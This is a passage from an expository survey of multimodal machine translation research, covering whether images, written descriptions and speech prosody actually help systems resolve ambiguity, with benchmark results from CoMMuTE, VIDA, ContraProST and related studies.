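$H_{\text{text}}$ contains the vectors for the sentence, $v$ is the vector for the picture, and $\Lambda$ is the gate, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. Training sets these numbers, so anyone can read them to see how far the gate has opened.

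On the main German test, the gate's average value after training was about $4.5 \times 10^{-21}$, so essentially nothing from the picture got through. The gate had started above 0.5 and closed gradually as the system learned to read the captions. Yet Gated Fusion scored 41.96 BLEU on this test, compared with 41.02 for the text-only system.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the pictures were acting as noise. A network trained on only 29,000 short captions can partly memorise them instead of learning to translate. Random disturbance during training makes memorising harder, so the network does better on new sentences. Methods that do this are called regularisation, and they work even if the disturbance carries no information.

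To check, they replaced the picture vectors with random numbers in three multimodal systems and tested each on six sets of captions. The systems with random numbers beat the text-only one in 13 of the 18 comparisons, and the systems with real pictures beat it in 14. The multimodal systems did better with real pictures than with random numbers in ten comparisons and worse in eight. Weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that keeps a network's parameters small, helped the text-only system about as much. With weight decay properly tuned, the text-only system matched or beat the two multimodal systems they compared it with.

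Network size mattered even more. Their text-only system, with 2.6 million parameters, scored 2.7 points higher than a standard one with 49 million, which scored 38.33. That difference is about three times what Gated Fusion gained from having pictures. A multimodal system could therefore look impressive simply because it was compared with a text-only system that was too large for so little data.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the masking test, this time hiding about 45 percent of the words. The text-only system scored 11.39 BLEU, Gated Fusion with random numbers scored 11.40, and Gated Fusion with real pictures scored 14.79. Random numbers can't reveal a missing word, so this gain must come from what the pictures show. The gate's average value was 0.047 with pictures but still 0.032 with random numbers, so an open gate doesn't prove that a system is getting anything useful.

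### Better image encoders

Wu and colleagues, like most researchers before them, used the older image network ResNet-50 and reduced each picture to a single vector. Li, Lv and colleagues (*On Vision Features in Multimodal Machine Translation*, 2022) tried newer encoders, mainly the Vision Transformer (ViT), which produces a vector for every patch of the picture. They also added an attention step that let each word draw on the patches most relevant to it. The table gives their English–German results on complete captions and on captions without the colour words. For the captions without colour words, they counted any form of the right German colour as correct.

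| System | BLEU, complete captions | Colours right, colour words hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.02 | 34.4 |
| Gate with ResNet-50 | 41.96 | 35.5 |
| Gate with ViT | 41.55 | 42.5 |
| Attention with ViT | 41.84 | 64.7 |

The last system got nearly twice as many colours right as the first two, but the BLEU scores did not reflect this. The system with ResNet-50 even scored higher, although it barely used its pictures. Li and colleagues found a similar mismatch with image features from a captioning network. These gave the highest score on the complete captions, 42.50, but did no better than a small ViT when words were missing.

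The better system also depended more on having the right picture. With up to four nouns missing from each caption, it scored 27.29 with the right pictures and 15.80 with the wrong ones, while the text-only system scored 21.64. The ResNet-50 system's score fell only from 21.74 to 20.79 when the pictures were wrong. So weak encoders were another reason early systems used their pictures so little, although a better encoder didn't help much when the caption was complete.

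Masking shows what a system can do with a picture when the text alone is not enough, but a masked word differs from an ambiguous one. The blank marks exactly where information is missing, whereas a system can produce a plausible translation of "bat" without the picture, and nothing in the sentence suggests that the translation might be wrong.

### Two pictures for the same sentence

A test of real ambiguity needs complete sentences whose meaning a picture could settle, and the usual test sets have very few. *Tackling Ambiguity with Images* (Futeral, Schmid and colleagues, 2022) found only 21 among the 1,000 captions of the main English–French test, and just six even among the 461 captions that organisers had chosen for their ambiguous verbs.

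CoMMuTE is a set of 155 ambiguous English sentences, each with two pictures and two translations. One sentence is "We'll have to get rid of that mole." With a picture of a mole on someone's skin, the correct French translation is "Il va falloir enlever ce grain de beauté". With a picture of the burrowing animal, it is "Il va falloir se débarrasser de cette taupe".

The system doesn't have to write a translation. It receives the sentence and one of the pictures, and the researchers compute how surprising it finds each of the two translations. Their measure is perplexity:

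$$\text{PPL}(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} q(y_i)^{-1/N}$$

$q(y_i)$ is the probability the system gives to the $i$-th token of the translation, and $N$ is the number of tokens. The exponent corrects for length, so that "grain de beauté" doesn't score worse just because it has more tokens than "taupe". The system is right if the correct translation has the lower perplexity. The researchers then repeat the comparison with the other picture.

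A text-only system scores exactly 50 percent on CoMMuTE because its input is the same for both pictures. If it prefers "taupe", it will be right when the picture shows the animal and wrong when it shows the skin. Knowing which meaning is more common can't raise its score. CoMMuTE is therefore stricter than an ordinary set of ambiguous sentences, where a system that always chooses the common meaning can appear to understand the picture.

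The scores need some care in reading, because they start from 50. If a system gets both pictures right for a share $r$ of the sentences and both wrong for a share $w$, its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1 + r - w}{2}$$

so $r - w = 2A - 1$. An accuracy of 60 percent means that the sentences with both pictures right outnumber those with both wrong by only 20 in 100.

### Training a translator not to ignore pictures

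Futeral and colleagues also built a translation system, VGAMT, to do well on this test. They began with a strong text-only translator trained on millions of sentence pairs. They froze its parameters so that it wouldn't lose its ability to translate, and added small trainable parts that bring in the picture. They trained these parts to translate Multi30K's captions with their photographs, and to fill in missing words in the English captions of about three million other images. The second task was meant to stop the system from learning to ignore its pictures, as Gated Fusion had.

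Futeral, Schmid and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Multimodal Machine Translation*, compared VGAMT with older systems. VGAMT scored 67.1 percent on French, 59.0 on German and 55.6 on Czech. Gated Fusion scored 50.0, 49.7 and 51.0, roughly what one would expect from a system with a closed gate.

By the formula above, 67.1 percent is a surplus of 34 sentences in 100. That was clear progress, but it left most of the test unsolved. The pictures allowed a higher score. Futeral and colleagues also used a model that measures how well a text fits an image to match the translations directly to the pictures, without translating anything. It chose correctly between 75 and 88 percent of the time, depending on the language.

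Their newer system, ZeroMMT, needs no human translations of captions at all. Its training adds up two penalties:

$$L = L_{\text{fill}} + 0.1 \cdot L_{\text{stay}}$$

$L_{\text{fill}}$ is large when the system does badly at filling in missing words with the help of the picture. $L_{\text{stay}}$ is large when its translations drift away from those of the original text-only translator. To see what each part does, they trained a small version of the system without one or the other:

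| Training | BLEU on ordinary test sets | CoMMuTE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 32.7 | 56.9 |
| Only staying close to the translator | 33.1 | 50.3 |
| Only filling in words | 14.1 | 58.9 |

When the system was trained on captions with no missing words, it learned to ignore the picture, even though every caption came with one. We would expect this from the argument about the second translator.

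The largest version of ZeroMMT averaged 61.6 percent over six languages. A French speaker compared its translations with those of the text-only translator it was based on, using 100 examples from CoMMuTE. ZeroMMT's translations were better in 34 cases and worse in two, and the rest were ties. On 100 captions from Multi30K, they were better in nine cases and worse in 11. Futeral and colleagues attributed the few worse translations to the system adding details that the sentence didn't need.

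They could also make the finished system rely more on the picture, by exaggerating whatever difference the picture makes:

$$\hat{f} = f_{\text{text}} + \gamma\,(f_{\text{picture}} - f_{\text{text}})$$

$f_{\text{text}}$ is the text-only translator's prediction for the next token and $f_{\text{picture}}$ is ZeroMMT's. When $\gamma$ is 1, the result is ZeroMMT's prediction. Raising $\gamma$ to 1.5 increased CoMMuTE accuracy to 65.8 percent and lowered BLEU on ordinary sentences by 0.8 points. Raising it to 3 increased accuracy to 71.7 percent but lowered BLEU by almost nine points. The system has no way to detect when the picture matters, so raising $\gamma$ also gives more weight to irrelevant pictures.

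### Does the content matter, or just having an image?

General vision-language models have largely replaced systems of this kind. Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova, who also ran the tests on culture-bound words, gave CoMMuTE's sentences to six such models in five languages. Each model translated every sentence four times, once without a picture, once with the right picture, once with a random one, and once with the one showing the opposite meaning. This time the models wrote their own translations, and chrF, a simpler version of chrF++, measured how close these came to the correct reference.

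The right picture raised all six models' scores, by 2.1 to 5.8 points. With a random picture, four of them stayed within about one point of their text-only scores, so having an image didn't help by itself. With the contradicting picture, all six did worse than with none. These results are strong evidence that the models use what the picture shows. For example, a picture of a riverbank improves the translation of "He finally made it to the bank" when the writer meant a river, but makes it worse when the writer meant a financial institution.

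Random pictures lowered the scores of both remaining models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 9.2. Gemini lost less, 6.4 points, when the picture showed the wrong meaning. This may be because a picture of the wrong kind of bank, for example, is still related to the sentence.

Gemini's results also show why Elliott's measure isn't enough by itself. Gemini scored 11.3 points higher with the right picture than with a random one, the largest difference of the six models, so by his measure it used pictures the most. But 9.2 of those points came from the random picture lowering its score. The right picture raised its score by only 2.1 points, the smallest gain of the six.

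Random pictures didn't push Gemini towards either meaning of the ambiguous word, so it must have lost most of its points elsewhere in the sentence. The required output format might be part of the reason. Each model had to return its translation in a small block of structured data, and if it didn't, Senderowicz Guerra and Khrapunova scored its whole reply. A model that commented on an irrelevant picture would have lost a lot of points that way, though they don't report whether any did.

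They ran each test only once, and the three commercial models used their default settings, which involve some randomness. They advise caution about differences of less than two points. The weaker models' gains are close to two points, but the larger gains and Gemini's losses are well over that.

### Harder ambiguities

CoMMuTE's sentences are short, and the ambiguity in each comes from a single word with two clear meanings. *VIDA* (Pan, Wang and Biemann, 2026) is a newer collection that covers a wider range. It has 2,500 English sentences with pictures and Chinese translations, selected from more than 26,000 candidates. It includes only sentences that two language models both classified as ambiguous without the picture, and two native Chinese speakers checked every translation.

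Most of the items contain ambiguous words. Another 312 are ambiguous as whole sentences, such as one saying that a woman has "got a green thumb", which could be about gardening or paint. The remaining 256 contain what Pan and colleagues call collective nouns, vague English words that the translation should replace with more specific ones. In one, a woman is holding an "object", and the expected Chinese word means "paddle".

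A language model trained for the purpose judges whether a translation gets each marked expression right. An item counts as correct only if all its marked expressions are right, and the word-level items have nearly two each on average. The judge agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 500 items. Pan and colleagues kept about 1,150 items for testing and tried two fairly recent models on them, with these results:

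| Model | Right picture (%) | No picture (%) | Random picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.47 | 38.10 | 36.09 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 44.46 | 36.18 | 34.35 |

Both models use the pictures, since each scores about eight points higher with the right picture than with none. But they still fail on more than half of the items, and they would have guessed most of their correct answers from the text alone. The picture matters much more for items where the whole sentence is ambiguous. On these, Qwen got 57.05 percent right with the picture and 35.58 percent without it.

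COMET is barely sensitive to whether the system has the picture. Qwen scored 86.38 with the right pictures and 84.61 with none, a difference of less than two points on a set where every item is supposed to need its picture.

Collective nouns were by far the hardest. Qwen got 12.50 percent of them right and Gemma 16.02 percent. These figures probably understate how well the models use pictures. The English word is "object", and the ordinary Chinese word for "object" is a faithful translation. The model may have recognized the paddle and still used the general word. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the picture shows what the object is, but a client who wanted a faithful translation might disagree.

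Nobody appears to have published VIDA scores, or tests with mismatched pictures, for the strongest models available in late 2026. Those models may do considerably better, but the results for older and newer Qwen models suggest some caution. The smaller and older Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 39.81 percent of the whole test right, about seven points less than Qwen3.5-27B. The picture added 8.5 points to the older model's score over its text-only base, and 8.4 points to the newer one's. By that comparison, the newer model was better at guessing from the text but no better at using the picture. However, the advantage of the correct picture over a random one was larger for the newer model, at 10.4 points against 7.7. The two models scored almost the same on collective nouns.

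### Training on written reasoning

Pan and colleagues also trained two small models, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to use pictures more carefully, with 1,352 items containing ambiguous words. One version of each model learned only from the finished translations. The other also learned to write out its reasoning in fixed steps: describe the picture, draft a translation, look for words that are still ambiguous, check the picture again, and correct only those words. The training items included no collective nouns or whole-sentence ambiguities.

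| Model and test items | As released (%) | Trained on translations (%) | Trained on reasoning too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, ambiguous words | 46.55 | 50.17 | 51.38 |
| InternVL3-8B, whole sentences | 50.00 | 55.45 | 58.97 |
| InternVL3-8B, collective nouns | 12.16 | 14.90 | 32.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ambiguous words | 46.38 | 49.31 | 46.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whole sentences | 51.28 | 52.56 | 60.26 |
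| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, collective nouns | 12.16 | 14.51 | 27.45 |

Written reasoning helped most with the kinds of ambiguity that were new to the models. On collective nouns, it roughly doubled the accuracy achieved with ordinary training, and a larger 14-billion-parameter model improved similarly. On whole sentences, the gain over ordinary training was statistically significant for Qwen but not for InternVL. Across the whole test, the small InternVL model got 48.78 percent right, slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B, which is several times its size but was not trained on these items.

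It is less clear what the models learned. The reasoning steps involve finding vague words and making them more specific, which is also how to score well on the collective nouns. The models might have learned to be specific more than to use the picture. Repeating the test with random pictures would help separate these possibilities, but Pan and colleagues did this only for models without the extra training.

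On the familiar kind of ambiguity, reasoning helped one model slightly and hurt the other. Pan and colleagues examined all 126 items that a model got right after ordinary training but wrong after training on reasoning. Only four of the errors came from misreading the picture. In 109, the model first reached a correct interpretation and then abandoned it. One sentence mentioned an "iPod's touch", meaning a touch screen like an iPod's. The model interpreted this correctly at first, but then connected the phrase with somebody physically touching something and changed a good translation into a wrong one.

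## Whether a written description can replace the picture

Vision-language models translate ambiguous sentences better with the right picture, but a few extra words might help them just as much. The note "the bat is an animal" would be enough to choose the right French word for "bat" without a photograph. If such notes work as well as pictures, then pictures help only by supplying information that text could also supply.

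### An interpreter with a webcam

*Vision-Grounded Machine Interpreting* (Fantinuoli, 2025) compares pictures with written descriptions for live speech translation. Its prototype transcribes what a speaker says, translates it and speaks the translation, while a webcam captures the room. An Italian who says "Passami la chiave" may want a key or a wrench, because "chiave" means both. If the webcam shows a workshop, she probably wants the wrench.

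For the experiment he put together 120 short utterances, each with a picture meant to settle its meaning. Forty contained an ambiguous word, like "plaster" in "The doctor gave him a plaster". Another 40 left a person's gender open, which matters in Italian, where "doctor" can be "dottore" or "dottoressa". The remaining 40 had an ambiguous structure, as in "Paul bought green shirts and shoes", where the shoes may or may not be green.

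GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, translated each utterance under four conditions: with the words alone, the words and the picture, the words and a written description of the picture, or the words and a description of an unrelated picture. GPT-4o also wrote the descriptions. Every utterance had two equally likely readings, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Ambiguity | Words only (%) | Description (%) | Picture (%) | Unrelated description (%) |
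|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 52.5 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 52.5 |
| Gender | 57.5 | 70.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Structure | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

The table's figures for gender and structure are a reconstruction. Fantinuoli's paragraphs on them repeat the same numbers with conflicting labels, so the table uses the interpretation that best fits his discussion.

For ambiguous words, the description raised the number of correct translations from 21 to 34 out of 40, which is very unlikely to be chance. The description also beat the picture, by 34 to 29, but this difference is not significant. The paper gives a p-value of about .065 in a garbled sentence that calls the picture "marginally better" than the description, although it scored lower, so the number may belong to another comparison. Either way, 40 items are too few to settle the matter. Fantinuoli used McNemar's test, which counts only the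 items where two conditions disagree. Even if the description had won all five disagreements and lost none, the exact version of the test would give

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 0.0625$$

which is still above the usual threshold of .05.

The description also had an advantage unrelated to its format, because the prompt told GPT-4o to use it to resolve ambiguities but gave no such instruction for the picture. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one might get more out of the picture. The safest conclusion is that a description can do roughly as well as a picture for ambiguous words.

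Unrelated descriptions gave the same accuracy on ambiguous words as no description, so the relevant descriptions helped because of their content. Fantinuoli concludes that misleading input does no harm, but the unrelated descriptions he tested were of random scenes, which give a model no reason to choose the wrong meaning of "plaster". He didn't test descriptions that contradicted the right meaning, or unrelated pictures, which have considerably lowered other models' scores.

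### The same information in another format

Chalmers gives a general reason to expect results like this. In his 2023 address, he asked whether sensing improves thinking, even on tasks that aren't about the senses. In people it seems to, since picturing a problem sometimes helps them solve it, but he found little sign of this in language models. At most, training on images gave GPT-4 a small lead over its text-only version on standardized exams, and he suspected that the images had simply supplied some facts missing from the text.

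Chalmers then imagines a text-only model that trains on everything a vision-language model trains on, with all the image data spelled out as text. If both models are powerful enough and alike in size and design, he expects them to do about equally well on tasks stated in words, because converting one format into the other would be almost trivial for them. He compares this to Mary leaving her black-and-white room. Seeing red gives her a new experience and a new concept, but if she was already an ideal reasoner, it's not clear that she can answer any question she couldn't answer before. An ordinary Mary might find some questions about colour easier after seeing red.

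The GPT-4 comparison is mainly of historical interest, and it didn't test this argument because the two versions had different information. A newer comparison has the same problem. *Is Multimodality still Required for Multimodal Machine Translation?* (Musacchio, Siciliani and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model of the same size and basic design. Neither received a picture. The vision-language model did better on seven of eight scores for translation between English and Italian. On Multi30K captions, for example, it scored 47.9 BLEU into Italian, and the text-only model scored 41.3.

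This looks like evidence against Chalmers, but the vision-language model had also trained on additional text, including image captions. Musacchio and colleagues think this probably explains its lead, since the test sentences were captions too. A proper test would have to give the text-only model the training pictures written out as numbers. A one-megapixel photograph would become three million numbers, so the experiment is hardly practical.

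Chalmers's argument is also about models good enough to handle either format, and GPT-4o may not have been. A description written from a picture can't contain more information about the right translation than the picture does. With $D$ for the description and the other letters as before,

$$I(Y; D \mid X) \le I(Y; V \mid X)$$

An ideal reader would therefore do at least as well with the picture as with the description. If GPT-4o really did better with the description, its weakness must have been in getting information out of pictures.

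### What a description leaves out

A description can also leave out much of what the picture shows. Fantinuoli found several that didn't mention a person's gender although the picture showed it. If GPT-4o was always right when the description contained the information it needed, and guessed correctly half the time when it didn't, its 34 correct answers on ambiguous words would mean that 28 of the 40 descriptions contained that information. Its 28 correct answers on gender would mean that only 16 did.

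The pictures for the structural ambiguities also contained the necessary information, but neither they nor their descriptions helped much. Fantinuoli's suggestion that visual cues can't supply the structure of a sentence seems too strong, because a photograph of green shirts and brown shoes rules out the reading of "green shirts and shoes" in which both are green. A translator who noticed this could write "camicie verdi e scarpe" in Italian, which makes only the shirts green. GPT-4o may have failed to connect the colours with the grammar, and some descriptions may not have mentioned the shoes' colour.

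A translation system seldom needs everything a picture shows. It usually only has to choose among a few possible translations, such as "batte" and "chauve-souris" for the English "bat". These differ in meaning, so a person who knows both languages and has seen the picture can usually say in a few words which one is right. A description would fall short if the system needed details that are hard to put into words, such as those most people would need to pick a stranger's face out of a crowd.

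It is hard to know in advance which details a description should mention. An English description might say "a wall" without saying whether it is indoors, but the choice of German word can depend on that. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, so "a blue car" may leave out the shade that a Russian translation needs. A photograph keeps such details even if the photographer didn't think they were important. This is the best reason to prefer a picture to a description. This reason is weaker if the description is written after the sentence, because the translator can then ask whether the wall is indoors. GPT-4o wrote Fantinuoli's descriptions without access to the sentence, and he suggests requesting particular details, such as gender, in future.

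Someone or something still has to see the scene before writing the description. In Fantinuoli's experiment, a model that had seen the pictures wrote the descriptions. His prototype also had trouble when several people were in view, because its general description of the scene wasn't a reliable guide to who was speaking.

The context claim still holds, because pictures did help GPT-4o choose the right translation. But the missing information doesn't have to come from a picture, since a good description can also supply it. A picture is often the most convenient source because a webcam or a film provides the information without anyone having to write anything.

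A longer source text may also replace the picture. Musacchio and colleagues compared 1,000 Multi30K captions with 400 entries of only a few words from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary with pictures. They expected pictures to matter more for the short entries, where the text offers few clues. In one short text, a translation program turned "remote" into "remoto", which means far away, when the right word for the picture was "telecomando", a remote control. With pictures, the largest Qwen model they tested got 67.5 percent of the short entries right in Italian, up from 61.5 percent. On the captions, pictures raised its score by only 1.2 BLEU points. The two measures aren't directly comparable, however, and pictures lowered the accuracy of another model, Llama 4 Scout, from 52.8 to 36.8 percent when it translated the short entries into English.

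### Labels on maps and diagrams

Maps and diagrams allow a more direct comparison between a picture and the text extracted from it. *ImgMT* uses illustrations from Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, many of which exist in several languages. The files store labels separately from the drawing, so the researchers could extract the exact text without text-recognition software. The collection has 35,612 pairs of matching images in 129 languages.

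Four models translated the labels from English into other languages. In every condition they received the correct text of the labels. In one they also received the full picture, and in another they received a version with the drawing removed, which showed only where the labels were. These are their chrF scores:

| Model | Text and full picture | Text and layout only | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
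| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.94 | 57.60 | 58.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.30 | 62.46 | 62.29 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.95 | 63.08 | 62.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 57.43 | 57.84 | 60.18 |

For three of the models, the picture made almost no difference. Qwen3.5 did significantly better without it.

The labels explain much of this. They average about nine characters, and roughly 60 percent are proper names, which a drawing will rarely help translate. Labels also give each other context. "Pupil" could mean a schoolchild, but not on a diagram that also labels the cornea and the retina. The models may also have failed to use pictures that would have helped, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The researchers conclude that their collection is poorly suited to measuring what pictures add to translation.

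On these illustrations, a translator needs almost nothing from the picture except the writing in it, so the picture matters far more when a model has to read the labels itself. In that test, Claude Haiku 4.5 misread or missed so much that it scored only 39.78, about 18 points lower than when it had the correct text. Kimi K3, the best of the four, lost less than two points. A fifth system, AnyTrans, used separate software to read the labels and passed the text to a language model, which translated it without the picture. It scored 57.50, not far behind Kimi K3's 61.30, and the difference in language models may explain some of the gap.

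### Descriptions for judging translations

Someone judging a translation may need the picture as much as the translator does. Standard scores such as COMET don't use the picture, and *Visual Semantics in MT Evaluation* (2026) tests whether a written description can make up for its absence. The study takes a version of COMET that can use neighbouring sentences as context and replaces those sentences with a one-sentence description of the picture, written by the vision-language model Gemma 3 in the language of the translation.

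Descriptions brought COMET scores slightly closer to human ratings of English image captions, but the improvement was not significant. They made another score, BERTScore, worse.

The researchers also scored translations of CoMMuTE's ambiguous sentences twice, once against the correct reference translation and once against the one with the wrong meaning. Scores from the version of COMET with descriptions changed the most, which the researchers count in its favour. But a metric that really relied on the description would still give a correct translation a high score when the reference was wrong. The large change may therefore show mostly that COMET depends on its reference. Gemma 3, which wrote the descriptions, was also one of the four translation systems in the study, so its descriptions helped to score its own translations. It came first on COMET with descriptions, though it also came first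 on ordinary COMET.

The human evaluation in the study is clearer, although it had only one rater, a native German speaker who scored German translations from 0 to 100 with and without the picture. All four systems averaged more than 90 without the picture. The averages fell when the rater could see it, by a large amount for the two text-only systems, and many individual scores moved close to 0 or 100. A fluent sentence about a mole can look correct until the rater sees from the picture that it is about the wrong kind of mole.

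The rater never saw a description in place of the picture, so the study doesn't show whether a description would have changed the scores as much. For a sentence like the one about the mole, it probably would have. Ul Haq and Castilho propose giving the picture directly to a vision-language model as the judge. Comparing that judge with one that reads a description, on the same translations, would better test whether the description loses anything from the picture.

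### What this means for reference

If a description improves a translation as much as a picture does, the improvement can't be evidence for the reference claim. A defender could reply that GPT-4o had to see the wrench before describing it, so a translator that reads the description is borrowing a connection made through vision. But if the translator can borrow that connection, text can pass it on, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue. Harnad would answer that borrowing works only for someone who already has some directly grounded words, and Fantinuoli's experiment has no bearing on that.

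Chalmers gives an example of how far borrowed reference might go. A speaker who can see someone says, "That person is hungry." A thinker that receives only text can reply about "that person" and mean the same individual, without having seen anyone. Similarly, a translator that reads about a wrench on a bench could perhaps refer to that particular wrench.

Chalmers also thinks that, if language models can have concepts and experiences at all, image input might give them a full concept of red, or even an experience of it, without improving their performance on any task stated in words. This returns to the puzzle of the typed-out photograph, and he considers three answers. Perhaps no language model has sensory concepts, with or without image input. Perhaps text-only models can have them too, when they process pictures spelled out as text. Or perhaps only models with image input have them, because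 images and text play different roles inside those systems. He leaves the question open but leans towards the view that text-only models can have them.

Even on that view, an ordinary description wouldn't be enough, because it leaves out most of the information in the image data. But translation tests can't show which of these possibilities is right, since a system can write "rouge" whether or not it has a full concept of red.

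## What the sound of speech adds to translation

A recording of a sentence contains its words and its prosody, which is the stress, pitch and timing of speech. A system that uses only the words has the same information as a text-only translator, and the spoken word "bat" is no more connected to a real bat than the written word is. Prosody is still part of the language, because speakers use it to show which of several possible meanings they intend.

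Recordings can also contain evidence about the speaker and the surroundings, such as a child's voice or a dog barking in the next room. Only this part of the sound resembles a photograph, because a bark comes from the dog itself rather than from a person talking about a dog.

### How a transcript loses the stress

"These are German teachers" has two meanings. If the speaker stresses "German", it normally means that they teach German, which is "professeurs d'allemand" in French. If the speaker stresses "teachers", it means that they come from Germany, so the French is "professeurs allemands". Stress is strong evidence but not proof, since a speaker might stress "German" to contrast these teachers with teachers from France.

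Many speech translation systems are cascades, which first transcribe the recording and then translate the transcript:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z\, p(z \mid a), \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_y\, p(y \mid \hat{z})$$

Here $a$ is the recording, $\hat{z}$ the most probable transcript and $\hat{y}$ the translation. The second step does not use the recording, so if both versions of the sentence are transcribed as "These are German teachers", both get the same French translation. Punctuation can preserve a little prosody, for example when the transcriber writes a question mark because the speaker's pitch rose at the end.

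A direct system estimates $p(y \mid a)$ without relying on a transcript, so it could use the stress. Whether it learns to do so depends on its training, as it does for systems that use pictures.

### Testing with pairs of recordings

*Speech is More Than Words* (Tsiamas et al., 2024) introduces ContraProST, a test of whether translation systems use prosody. A GPT-4 model wrote English sentences whose meaning changes with prosody and translated both meanings into German, Spanish and Japanese. A speech synthesizer spoke each sentence in two ways. In one example, prosody shows whether "German teachers" means teachers of German ("Deutschlehrer") or teachers who are German ("deutsche Lehrer"). In another, a pause shows whether John laughed while he was at a party or ridiculed the party. After filtering, about 1,300 to 1,400 examples remained for each language.

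A system translates both recordings, and xCOMET, a relative of COMET, measures how well each output matches each reference. With $q$ for that score, the system solves an example only if

$$q(y_a, \hat{y}_a) > q(y_b, \hat{y}_a) \quad \text{and} \quad q(y_b, \hat{y}_b) > q(y_a, \hat{y}_b)$$

where $y_a$ and $y_b$ are the two references and $\hat{y}_a$ and $\hat{y}_b$ are the system's translations of the two recordings. A system that always gives both recordings the same translation scores zero, because one output can't be closer to each reference than to the other. Tsiamas and colleagues tested 31 versions of systems from six families. These are some of the averages over the three languages:

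| System | Type | Examples solved (%) | Overall xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN-13B | Direct | 14.8 | 0.933 |
| SeamlessM4T | Direct | 13.1 | 0.975 |
| SeamlessM4T | Cascade | 8.9 | 0.979 |
| Whisper and NLLB | Cascade | 5.2 | 0.980 |
| HuBERT and NLLB | Cascade, no punctuation | 2.5 | 0.956 |

The two SeamlessM4T rows are the best comparison because both use the same model. Direct translation solved about four more examples in 100 than the cascade. The direct systems also did significantly better across the 31 versions, although one comparison in Japanese was borderline. But all the scores are low, and the system with the best overall xCOMET score was a cascade that solved only about one example in 20.

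The systems had picked up more prosody than their translations showed. In a looser test, Tsiamas and colleagues compared the probabilities that systems gave to the two reference translations. For most systems, the difference was in the right direction about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Systems had the most trouble with stress. The only distinction they made consistently in their own translations was between questions and statements, which a cascade can also make with a question mark.

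Training data probably explains much of this. Few collections of translated speech have translations that depend on how the speaker said the words, so a system can learn from them without using prosody. The test is also limited by its synthetic speech, in which its authors found that the intended prosody was sometimes too faint. It doesn't show how often prosody matters in ordinary conversation.

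### Speech-capable language models

Newer systems attach a speech encoder to a large language model. Some write a transcript first but keep the recording available while they translate, which should combine the advantages of both designs. Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025), in *Listening or Reading?*, trained such a model and found that it behaved almost exactly like a cascade. By their measure, the recording accounted for about 2 percent of what influenced the translation. When they replaced words in the transcript with false ones, changing "The crust is about 70 km thick" to "The sun shines about 70 km thick", for example, the model's translations got worse at almost the same rate with or without the recording.

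They then trained other versions of the model to rely less on the transcript. One learned mostly from examples without any transcript, and another from examples in which a quarter of the transcripts contained false words. These are the average ContraProST scores for German and Spanish:

| Training | Transcript only | Transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.33 | 16.62 |
| Mostly without transcripts | 15.37 | 16.67 |
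| With some false transcripts | 15.42 | 17.65 |

Romero-Díaz and colleagues gave half a point for ties, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the 2024 test. The difference between the columns, which matters more, is 1.3 points with ordinary training and 2.2 points with false transcripts. Training with false transcripts also made the model much better at recovering from transcription errors. ZeroMMT learned to use pictures in a similar way, from captions with missing words. Both systems started to use the second input when they could no longer rely on the text.

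*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), a much larger comparison, seems to favour cascades. It tested 22 systems on 16 collections of speech and found cascades the most reliable overall. They were also steadier on emotional speech. On acted Chinese conversations, for example, a cascade of Whisper and the language model Aya scored 78.1, against 72.3 for Voxtral, one of the best speech-capable models. Papi and colleagues contrast this with the 2024 finding that direct systems capture prosody better.

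The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Papi and colleagues used scores that compare a translation with the written source. These scores don't reward a system for choosing words that fit an angry or joking tone, so the comparison shows that a raised or trembling voice disturbs cascades less, but not that cascades convey the emotion better. In noisy recordings, however, nearly all the speech-capable models held up at least as well as the cascades. The cascades' transcribers often produced words nobody had said, and the language model then translated them. This is an advantage of having the sound, but it comes from recovering the words rather than the tone.

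### Swapping the recording

Replacing a picture with an unrelated one reveals whether a system uses what the picture shows. Replacing a recording is less informative because it also changes the words. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with automatic judges of translation quality in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*. One judge, the speech-capable model Qwen2.5-Omni, rated translations from the recording alone. Its correlation with human ratings, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, fell from 32.0 to 3.9 when each translation came with the wrong recording.

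So the judge did use the recordings, but on ContraProST it couldn't pick out the translation that matched the speaker's prosody. It gave most pairs identical scores, so it must have relied mainly on the words. A test of prosody has to keep the words the same and change only how the speaker says them, as ContraProST does.

None of the judges that Züfle and colleagues tested could reliably assess prosody or the speaker's gender, even with prompts that told the language model to pay attention to the voice. The information was often available, though, since a small classifier could use the internal states of Qwen2.5-Omni to recover the speaker's gender, the emotion, and whether the sentence was a question. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports much the same outside translation. In three of the four audio models it examined, intonation and emotion could still be recovered from what the audio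 encoder passed to the language model.

Speech models also struggle with stress in other tests. In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) found that leading models were poor at telling which meaning a speaker's stress implied, though further training on 17,000 examples helped considerably. *DEBATE* (2025) tested three models on ambiguous Mandarin sentences. All three did badly on stress, and Qwen2-Audio was close to random.

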